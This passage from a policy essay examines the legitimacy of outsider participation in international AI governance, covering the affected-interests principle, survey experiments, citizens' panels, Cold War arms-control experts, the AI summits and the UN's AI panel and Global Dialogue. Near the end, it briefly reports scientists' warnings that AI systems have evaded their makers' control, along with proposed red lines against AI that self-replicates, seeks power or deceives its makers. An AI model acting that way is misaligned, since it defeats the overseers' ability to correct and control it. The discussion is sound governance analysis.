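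Most outsiders can therefore offer throughput legitimacy at best. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, calls it indispensable but no substitute for input or output legitimacy, so a well-run consultation doesn't make up for a treaty that fails.

Legitimacy can mean either a moral standard or a public belief. People may accept a rigged process because their government lied to them about it, or distrust a fair one. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's beliefs about the legitimacy of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did. An AI forum could therefore gain public trust by getting campaigners to praise it, without changing how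 it runs its meetings.

What people learn about an organisation also affects how legitimate they think it is. For *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about seven international organisations. Information about procedures and information about performance both affected people's beliefs about legitimacy.

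### Who should have a say

The usual moral argument for widening participation is the affected-interests principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that democracy is good because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control.

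The principle is hard to apply. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it ends up covering almost everyone. Suppose a cabinet must decide whether to let a company release a powerful AI model. Call-centre workers in Manila may lose their jobs if it agrees, and patients in Lagos may wait longer for a new drug if it refuses. Nobody knows which group the decision will affect until the cabinet has made it, so the cabinet would have to consult both first.

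The cabinet also chose the options. It could have considered nationalising the company or banning such models, and each of those would affect other people. So whoever sets the agenda would also decide who gets a say. To avoid this, Goodin extends the principle to everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which is nearly everybody in the world.

One reply is to count only significant effects, as in Warren's wording. That would exclude most foreigners from a decision about a village car park, but far fewer from a decision about a model that could help somebody start a pandemic. Another reply is to give a say only to people whom a decision legally binds. But an American rule that binds chip exporters may matter a good deal to a Kenyan hospital that it doesn't bind.

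Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who gets a vote, but there should still be limits on what people can vote on. He argues that these limits follow from the logic of democracy itself. A vote to abolish some people's right to vote looks like a clear case of what these limits would rule out.

Even if everyone gets a say, some people have much more at stake than others. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether votes should reflect this. Suppose a decision about machine translation would put 1,000 translators out of work and save a million customers a little money. With equal votes, the translators would have about 0.1% of the total. If votes were proportional to stakes, and each translator's stake counted as 50 and each customer's as 0.1, the translators would have a third (50,000 out of 150,000). But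 whoever chooses the numbers 50 and 0.1 has a lot of power over the result.

A rival proposal from Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like, so nobody would have to measure anyone's stake. However, someone seriously affected by many decisions would have to spread her votes thinly, while someone with a comfortable life could save them for one favourite cause.

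### What the principle implies for AI

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) write in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe develop AI, a technology with long-term consequences for the whole world. These companies can operate in many countries, and a state with loose rules may gain an advantage over its neighbours. Multinational companies and private standards bodies also play a prominent part in making the rules. Tallberg and colleagues think it far from certain that the public will have much influence, whether through open consultation or through representatives.

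Many governments have had little influence either. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

If the problem is that decisions affect people who have no say, a Kenyan official has a better claim to an extra seat than an American historian or investor, because the official answers to a government that is supposed to look after some of those people. The historian is affected by AI about as much as any other citizen, so the principle gives her no special claim.

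### Experiments on public belief

Experiments can test whether including outsiders makes the public more accepting of a decision. The best-known ones concern climate talks. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran survey experiments with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) summarises three of them.

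In the first experiment, participants filled five places in their country's delegation to the next climate conference. Most chose a fairly even mix of officials and civil society representatives. Before choosing, some participants had read that negotiations should be transparent and representative, others that they should be effective, and others nothing. What they read made no difference to the mix. People seem to like having civil society in delegations, but not necessarily for the reasons political scientists give.

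In the second experiment, one group saw a delegation of officials only. The other saw a delegation that also included people from an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated how transparent and representative the talks would be, and whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement. The two groups' ratings differed very little. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about the same.

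In the third experiment, participants first rated talks with a mixed delegation, then learned that only officials would attend from the following year, and rated the talks again. Their ratings fell "dramatically" on transparency, representation and effectiveness. Another group was told of the opposite change, and its ratings rose substantially. Gampfer gives no figures, so the size of the fall is unclear. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because the change was the only new information participants had before they answered the same questions again, and they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

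The pattern wasn't confined to one country. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an EU account of the research project behind this work, covers experiments in India, the United States and China. It reports that including civil society did not by itself appear to raise legitimacy, but that changing existing practice had substantial effects. The Chinese experiment, with 932 people, was designed to see whether findings from democracies would hold elsewhere, according to *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?*

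Read (2022) repeated the second experiment in Germany for a student thesis at Leiden University, *Civil Society and Global Environmental Governance*, and did find that including civil society increased public support. The thesis relied partly on a convenience sample, so it is weaker evidence than the original. But including civil society had its strongest effect on whether people expected the delegation to have the expertise to solve the problem. If that is right, much of the gain in legitimacy depends on the public believing that outsiders improve decisions, and the two arguments for inviting them would be less separate in people's minds than in theory.

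If these results carry over to AI, a forum that has always included civil society will get little public credit for it, but one that stops inviting civil society could lose a lot of trust. Governments should therefore be wary of inviting campaigners to one meeting as a gesture and dropping them from the next.

### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide newer evidence about AI itself. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

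Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each mattered. People chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56% of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong and differed between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

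Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance. That is plausible, but people can like a rule without thinking that the right people made it. Their experiment also didn't include civil society participation as an option, so it can't show whether respondents would trust a treaty more if campaigners had helped to write it. An earlier survey of experts and American voters, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), came closer by asking respondents to choose who should manage the risks of advanced AI, but it grouped NGOs with international treaties and organisations in a single answer.

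Poll answers about who should regulate AI also depend heavily on the question. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a Schwartz Reisman Institute poll in which people preferred AI developers to regulate AI, but only 21% said yes when asked whether they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

### Technologists as stand-ins for the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a few AI researchers could not speak for everyone else in an exercise, even though they are citizens too. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

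| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Worried that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

The first three gaps are very large. They are consistent with Joshua Kertzer's experiments, because two groups can react alike to a change in a question and still start from very different opinions. AI experts are also a much more unusual group than politicians and officials, because they have chosen to spend their careers on AI.

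In the forecasting panel described earlier, the experts thought an AI-driven disaster by 2050 much more likely than the public did, so they are not simply more relaxed about AI. The two groups can also agree, as the last row of the table shows. An AI researcher might therefore represent public opinion well on regulation but badly on whether AI is worth having, and an organiser can find that out only by asking the public.

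Other well-placed people have a milder version of the same problem. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with all other respondents. This elite favoured safety over innovation less strongly, and governments over technology firms more strongly. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. Most historians and investors would fall into the elite group, so adding them to a room of officials would still leave an elite meeting.

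### Unelected groups and rich ones

Nobody elects campaign groups, although they seem a better source of legitimacy than professors. Bernauer and Betzold (2012), in *Civil society in global environmental governance*, point out that many NGOs lack democratic legitimacy themselves. Read describes a related criticism, that NGOs start with their own principles and invite people to support them, whereas a representative would start with what people already think. Many NGOs also depend on government money. Read quotes an estimate that an NGO can take up to half its income from outside sources before government funders put it under heavier political pressure.

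The criticism that outsiders lack a mandate is right if a group claims to speak for the public or wants a vote, but much weaker if the group only wants to attend, question and object. A journalist or campaigner needs no mandate to ask a minister why a clause disappeared from a treaty, and negotiators can answer a good objection on its merits whoever makes it.

Unequal funding is harder to deal with. Tallberg and colleagues cite research which found that non-state groups' participation in international governance depends largely on their finances, and they warn that technology companies have far more to spend than civil society groups. A group in London can send someone to every meeting in Geneva, while one in Lusaka may not be able to afford the flight. The 2011 climate conference had 1,490 accredited observer organisations, most of them environmental groups, research institutions and business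 associations, but we can tell little from that count about whose views the negotiators heard.

Organisers can require groups to publish their main funders, reserve places for each region and pay for travel. The coin-jar experiment suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough. Reserving regional places does more because it changes who is present. But a lawyer from a capital city with a foreign degree and a foreign grant may have more in common with the other delegates than with most people in her country, so a regionally balanced group can still be socially narrow.

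Another objection is that governments already represent their citizens. If voters dislike an AI treaty, they can elect someone who will leave it. Giving campaigners extra influence would then let some citizens count twice, once as voters and again as members of a pressure group. This is a strong objection to giving campaigners a vote, but a weaker argument for excluding them. Many governments aren't freely elected, and even the best ones don't answer to the foreigners their decisions affect. Voters also choose a government for many reasons. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led rules, is further from what people say they want than any other major power's approach, and this holds among Americans too. An elected government may still be entitled to go against public opinion in surveys, but it can't claim that voters specifically approved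 its AI policy.

Governments do already consult the public directly. *Lost in Translation* compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia invited comments on AI policy, using five questions that would suit almost any consultation:

- How and when did the government ask?
- Who replied?
- What did it give people to help them form a view?
- Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of the public?
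- Is there evidence that it used the answers?

The last question matters most for throughput legitimacy, because people have no influence if a government collects their comments and then ignores them.

### A citizens' panel on AI

A citizens' assembly avoids several of these problems by choosing people at random. Organisers usually send many invitations and then draw members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and write recommendations.

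Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected citizens met over three weekends and set out what they wanted from European AI policy.

Nobody elected those sixty people either. They have a claim to be heard because they resemble the public and didn't put themselves forward to advance a cause or a financial interest. The resemblance is only approximate. In a perfectly random sample of sixty, an opinion that half the country holds could easily have anywhere from about 37% to 63% support. People who give up three weekends to discuss AI also probably differ from those who decline. Still, a group that makes up 5% of the population has only about a 5% chance of being missing from a random sample of sixty, compared with about 54% in a random draw for a twelve-player exercise.

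An assembly also gives historians, investors and AI researchers a more suitable role. As witnesses, they explain what they know without having to pretend to represent anyone. The citizens then decide what they would accept. The Ottawa workshop proposed a similar division of work.

Organisers can still influence an assembly by choosing its questions and witnesses, and governments can ignore its recommendations. A Belgian panel also does not represent people affected in other countries, such as Kenya. Several countries could run panels on the same question with the same briefing materials, which would at least show whether their publics disagree.

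Organisers would probably do better to hold a citizens' panel before an exercise than to seat one random citizen among eleven officials. Suppose players in an earlier game had split over whether to accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for much faster medical research. A panel could spend a weekend on that question, and the organisers could put its answer and reasons in the next game's briefing papers. The players could still reject the answer, and the organisers could ask them why in the debrief.

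## How much influence outsiders have in international AI forums

Governments have invited outsiders to every large international meeting on AI since 2023. An invitation may let someone only attend, or it may let them help write the final text, so it helps to distinguish four levels of participation: attending, speaking, drafting and deciding.

The scale is a shorter version of one by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) she described American cities that put poor residents on planning committees but gave them no power over the plans. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or "cure" them of their complaints. On the highest, residents run the programme.

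| Level | What the outsider can do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Be in the room and hear what officials plan | Informing, or manipulation if the organisers present attendance as support |
| Speaking | Put a view to the people who will decide | Consultation |
| Drafting | Write or amend the text | Placation if officials can ignore the draft, partnership if they have to negotiate changes |
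| Deciding | Approve or block the result | Delegated power and citizen control |

The levels describe a person's formal position, which is only a rough guide to influence. A campaigner who is not admitted to a meeting may have persuaded a minister the week before, and a scientist can draft a text that nobody uses. Arnstein also wrote about residents with little power, which hardly describes the head of a large AI company. A higher level is not always better, since few outsiders have a mandate that would justify giving them a vote.

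### The test-ban experts of 1958

Scientists were given a drafting role in the summer of 1958. The American and Soviet governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but neither would sign one without a way to catch the other cheating. They sent experts to Geneva to work out whether cheating could be detected. The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries.

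The experts designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. Each land post would have a staff of about 30 and instruments to pick up seismic waves, sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Aircraft would collect air samples. The size of the network was partly a political choice, because more posts could detect smaller explosions but would also put more foreigners on Soviet soil.

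The hardest problem was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, so every seismometer should first register a push, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts had good records from only one deep underground test, a small American one in 1957. They used these to estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of about five kilotons, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

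The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. In October the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The new data showed that the first push of the seismic wave was harder to detect at long range than the experts had assumed. An explosion of a given size also produced a weaker signal than they had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. American scientists now thought the Geneva network would perform only as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle it about 300-fold.

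American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviet side treated the experts' report as a settled bargain and refused to reopen it. A second technical group failed to agree at the end of the year. In 1963 the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and they never built the network.

The scientists had influence because their report started the negotiations, but governments chose them and decided what to do with their draft. The episode also shows the risk of fixing a technical finding in a political agreement too early. An AI treaty that limited models by the computing power used to train them could have the same problem if developers found a way to get the same abilities with less.

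### Pugwash and networks of experts

Other scientists met on their own initiative. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and the Pugwash conferences became the best-known track 2 dialogue of the Cold War. At the London conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more inspections, and the idea lapsed. The black boxes are still an unusually clear case of a proposal passing from an unofficial meeting into an official negotiation within months.

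The political scientist Peter Haas gave the most influential account of how this happens. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Leaders turn to these professionals when they are unsure what a problem is or where their country's interest lies. Members of the network then take up government posts and bring its ideas with them. Haas's main example was the clean-up of the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments in which marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence adopted stronger controls. Algeria's government was among them, although it had at first suspected that the scheme was a way to hold back its industry.

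In the same year, Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, gave a similar account of nuclear arms control. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists, including Thomas Schelling, argued that the superpowers should make deterrence more stable instead of waiting for disarmament. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration. The idea reached Soviet scientists and officials through the Pugwash conferences and years of official talks, and according to Adler, it helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

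Sceptics object that states listen to experts only when it suits them. The test-ban dispute fits this view fairly well. The American government had eminent physicists on both sides, so a president could find a qualified scientist to support either policy. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the case against missile defences in 1967, and his government accepted it only after the United States had begun a defence programme of its own. The experts may have persuaded Soviet leaders by then, or the leaders may have changed their minds because they feared the American programme.

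The sceptics are probably right about when governments listen, but they probably understate how much influence experts have once that happens. A government that wants an agreement for its own reasons still needs someone to design it, and experts usually do. Algeria's change of mind is harder for the sceptics to explain, because its interests as a developing country hadn't obviously changed.

Haas's account also suggests that AI experts will probably have less influence than the Mediterranean's ecologists did, because AI experts don't share beliefs about cause and effect. Specialists and superforecasters in the forecasting tournaments still disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is after months of argument, so a government that dislikes one group's advice can easily turn to another.

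### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that about 100 people took part. A few research and campaign groups were among them, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the British union federation, signed an open letter complaining that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and paid too much attention to remote dangers. In their declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI. They also acknowledged other concerns, such as bias and privacy, and said that civil society had a part to play.

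In Seoul, in May 2024, companies had more influence than campaigners. Company heads joined national leaders in an online session, and 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk at which it would stop developing or releasing a model. Governments had encouraged the promise, but each company would choose its own limit. The companies therefore had close to the final say on how much danger is acceptable, a question the Ottawa workshop wanted to leave to a political process.

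The Paris AI summit in February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants. Beforehand, its organisers consulted over 10,000 citizens and some 200 organisations, and set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders. However, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the groups' impact varied and that access to the main summit was restricted. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained little about catastrophic risks, but the United States and Britain refused.

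India could reasonably claim that its summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the most open so far. It was the first in the series to let in the general public and the first held in a developing country. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants. The government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, accredited other organisations' events, and put civil society sessions on the main programme. The hosts wanted "middle powers" to have more say over AI, and more than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration.

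Most of the critics' complaints concern what outsiders could do beyond attending. Civil society could not enter on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, welcomed the summit's openness but pointed out that this exclusion contradicted it. She also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Her panel, the only all-women one, had the last slot on the last day, in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo see a wider pattern of corporate capture, in which executives define terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" while few people are present to challenge them.

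Hickok and colleagues credit India with making space for civil society, but write that the government set the terms of inclusion without negotiating them. They found little connection between the civil society sessions and the decisions on the main agenda. They think the declaration falls short on human rights and lacks a mechanism for checking whether countries keep their voluntary commitments. Hickok and her three co-authors have a stake in this argument because they all work for organisations that ran events in Delhi and want a larger part in future summits. But even readers who don't share their politics can see that people who were locked out on the main day had no chance to speak to the leaders in the hall.

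| Summit | Who got in | Highest level for civil society | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 invited participants | Speaking, for a few groups | 28 countries and the EU warn of serious risks and promise to cooperate |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invited participants, with company heads in the leaders' online session | Speaking | Government statements, and 16 companies' own safety commitments |
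| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 invited participants | Speaking, with some part in preparing the summit | About 60 countries support inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The general public, except on the day of Modi's speech | Speaking, with some part in preparing the summit | More than 90 countries support wider access to AI, through voluntary measures |

Attendance rose about 6,000-fold between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while civil society's formal level of influence hardly changed. After New Delhi, civil society organisers asked for the next level up in *From Delhi to Geneva*, a paper from the Global Network Initiative, which is a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. It calls for working groups or steering committees through which outsiders could help set agendas and draft outcomes, and for published summaries of how their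 input affected the result.

Outsiders would have to win any rights again at every summit. The summit series has no secretariat or rules, so each host government decides whom to admit and isn't bound by rights that an earlier host granted.

### The UN's 40 scientists

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025, created and set rules for a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Both may deal only with civilian uses, so neither can take up autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions.

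The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general issues an open call for candidates and recommends a list for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

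More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, chose the members after a review by three UN bodies, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Some are therefore officials. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, whom the governments at Bletchley had already chosen to lead a scientific report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

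Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the administration of the UN's AI panel and a bigger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Under the compromise, the secretary-general must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly has the final vote.

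The UN General Assembly approved the list of experts for its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against the list and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped manage a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

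The panel's job is to summarise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its members draft the report and control its contents but have no part in deciding policy. When the co-chairs presented their preliminary report in July, they made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

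For the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line. This lets them water down the findings, but makes it harder for them to disown the result afterwards. The AI experts' greater freedom gives governments less reason to feel bound by what they write.

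Some outside researchers question how independent the UN panel is. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel's first report leaves open how the panel understands and protects its independence. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them. The three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates for the panel also help run the Global Dialogue, which gives the panel another reason to agree on and publish these procedures.

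### Two days at the Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Three months earlier, 32 organisations had written to the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to people outside government. They also asked for a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, including with the final summary, and a published account of how the UN had used each contribution. They argued that these requests followed from promises UN members had already made.

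Outsiders had plenty of chances to comment before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN received 1,532 written submissions, and civil society sent the largest share. More than half came from Asia and Africa (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Admission to the meeting was also fairly broad for people representing organisations, but nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

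At the event itself, an outsider and a government jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions. This gave outsiders more influence than speaking would, because a chair can help decide who talks and about what. The main plenaries separated governments and outsiders more. On the first morning, governments had a two-hour session, followed by a one-hour mixed session, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The closing sessions divided the time more evenly. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives an hour and a half to government statements and the same to a mixed session. Since governments also spoke in the mixed sessions, outsiders must have had less than half of the time in these plenaries.

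Organisers and participants describe the two days differently. The United Nations counts more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 outside organisations. The day after the event ended, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, gave lower figures for people and countries but a higher one for organisations, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Five civil society coalitions thanked the co-chairs but wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that they had few opportunities to deal directly with governments. At a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, participants called some consultations "more monologue than dialogue". The Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, acknowledged there that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language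 barriers.

The Dialogue was never meant to negotiate anything. It ended with a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves, in which they listed four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Countries remain unequal in computing power, skills and institutions, and need investment and cooperation.
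- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

In the written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Capacity appears in the first two of the co-chairs' points of agreement. Safety in general had a whole thematic discussion but has no point of its own. This doesn't prove that the co-chairs ignored outsiders, because governments may have disagreed too much about safety for it to count as a point of agreement.

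The five coalitions also wanted the summary to support a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The four points include neither request. They do include human rights, but that topic had been on the agenda since the 2025 resolution, so the coalitions can't claim much credit for its inclusion.

Other results were voluntary. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for sharing AI skills, and organisations posted more than 350 commitments and projects of their own on a UN website. Aneja and Gupta see the Dialogue's lack of any formal path from evidence to decisions as a basic weakness. They argue that many of the harms under discussion were already well documented, so a way to make governments and companies act would have been more useful than another chance to describe them.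 But several participants in a later discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues thought the Dialogue had given governments in the global South their first real opportunity to shape AI governance. Those governments were among the outsiders with the best claim to a seat under the affected-interests principle, so this is a real gain even if campaigners got little from it.

Company executives had easier access to leaders that summer. In June, France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries. In July, Rwanda's president, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a body of heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon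 and Microsoft, and mention no campaign groups. Neither the lunch nor the commission gave the executives a vote on policy. The biggest weakness of the four-level scale is that a campaigner who waits for three minutes at a plenary microphone and an executive who has lunch with a president both count only as "speaking".

### Scientists who meet on their own

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, are the nearest thing to Pugwash for AI. The group met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The Venice participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The scientists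 draft and sign their own statements, but governments don't have to read them.

The Shanghai statement is the latest on the series' own list. The scientists warned that some AI systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to evade their makers' control. They asked governments to require developers to demonstrate that powerful systems are safe before deploying them. They also called for verifiable international "red lines" (things no AI system may do) and more research on systems that are safe by design.

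The most likely case of outsiders influencing an official text comes from an earlier meeting. In Beijing, in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Two months later, ministers in Seoul listed severe risks that included deception, help with chemical or biological weapons, and "autonomous replication" without human approval. The two lists are closely alike, but AI companies and testing groups had been discussing the same dangers since at least 2023, so the ministers' staff could have found them elsewhere. Chinese scientists had helped write the Beijing list, but China did not sign the Seoul statement.

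The phrase "red lines" has since spread. In September 2025, Maria Ressa announced an appeal at the UN in which more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, says Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities at the Global Dialogue, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. The scientists could take some credit for this, and so could the rights groups that want to ban mass surveillance, though their lists of red lines have little in common.

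The people involved may have had more influence than the statements. Bengio has taken part in the scientists' dialogues and now leads both of the main official reports on the science of AI. Ressa announced the appeal and became co-chair of the UN panel five months later. This fits the pattern Haas described, in which members of a network take up official posts. It also makes the network's influence harder to measure, because a panel barred from making recommendations can still choose which dangers to describe.

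### An exercise beside the Dialogue

On 7 July, the Dialogue's second day, Chatham House, a London think tank, co-hosted a tabletop exercise in Geneva about regional diplomacy after an AI incident. No after-action report or list of players appears to be public, so people who did not attend cannot tell what the players decided or whether any diplomat took an idea back to the Dialogue.

Chatham House's own view from four months earlier is public. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could lead to lasting international agreements if decision-makers have prepared for it. It calls for governments, companies and international institutions to develop "off-the-shelf" treaties that states could adopt quickly, with red lines already written in. It also calls for national AI safety institutes to have the standing of public authorities before a crisis begins.

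If governments took this advice, outsiders might have more influence than they get at a summit. Ministers in a crisis have little time to write a treaty and would probably start from whatever draft was available. The risk, as with the 1958 experts, is that a draft written years earlier may rest on technical assumptions that no longer hold. If an account of the Geneva exercise appears and shows that its players wanted ready-made treaties, it would be worth checking whether the hosts had put the idea in the briefing papers.

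### New York and Geneva in 2027

The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The civil society coalitions want the new co-chairs to consult them at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all groups, and to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

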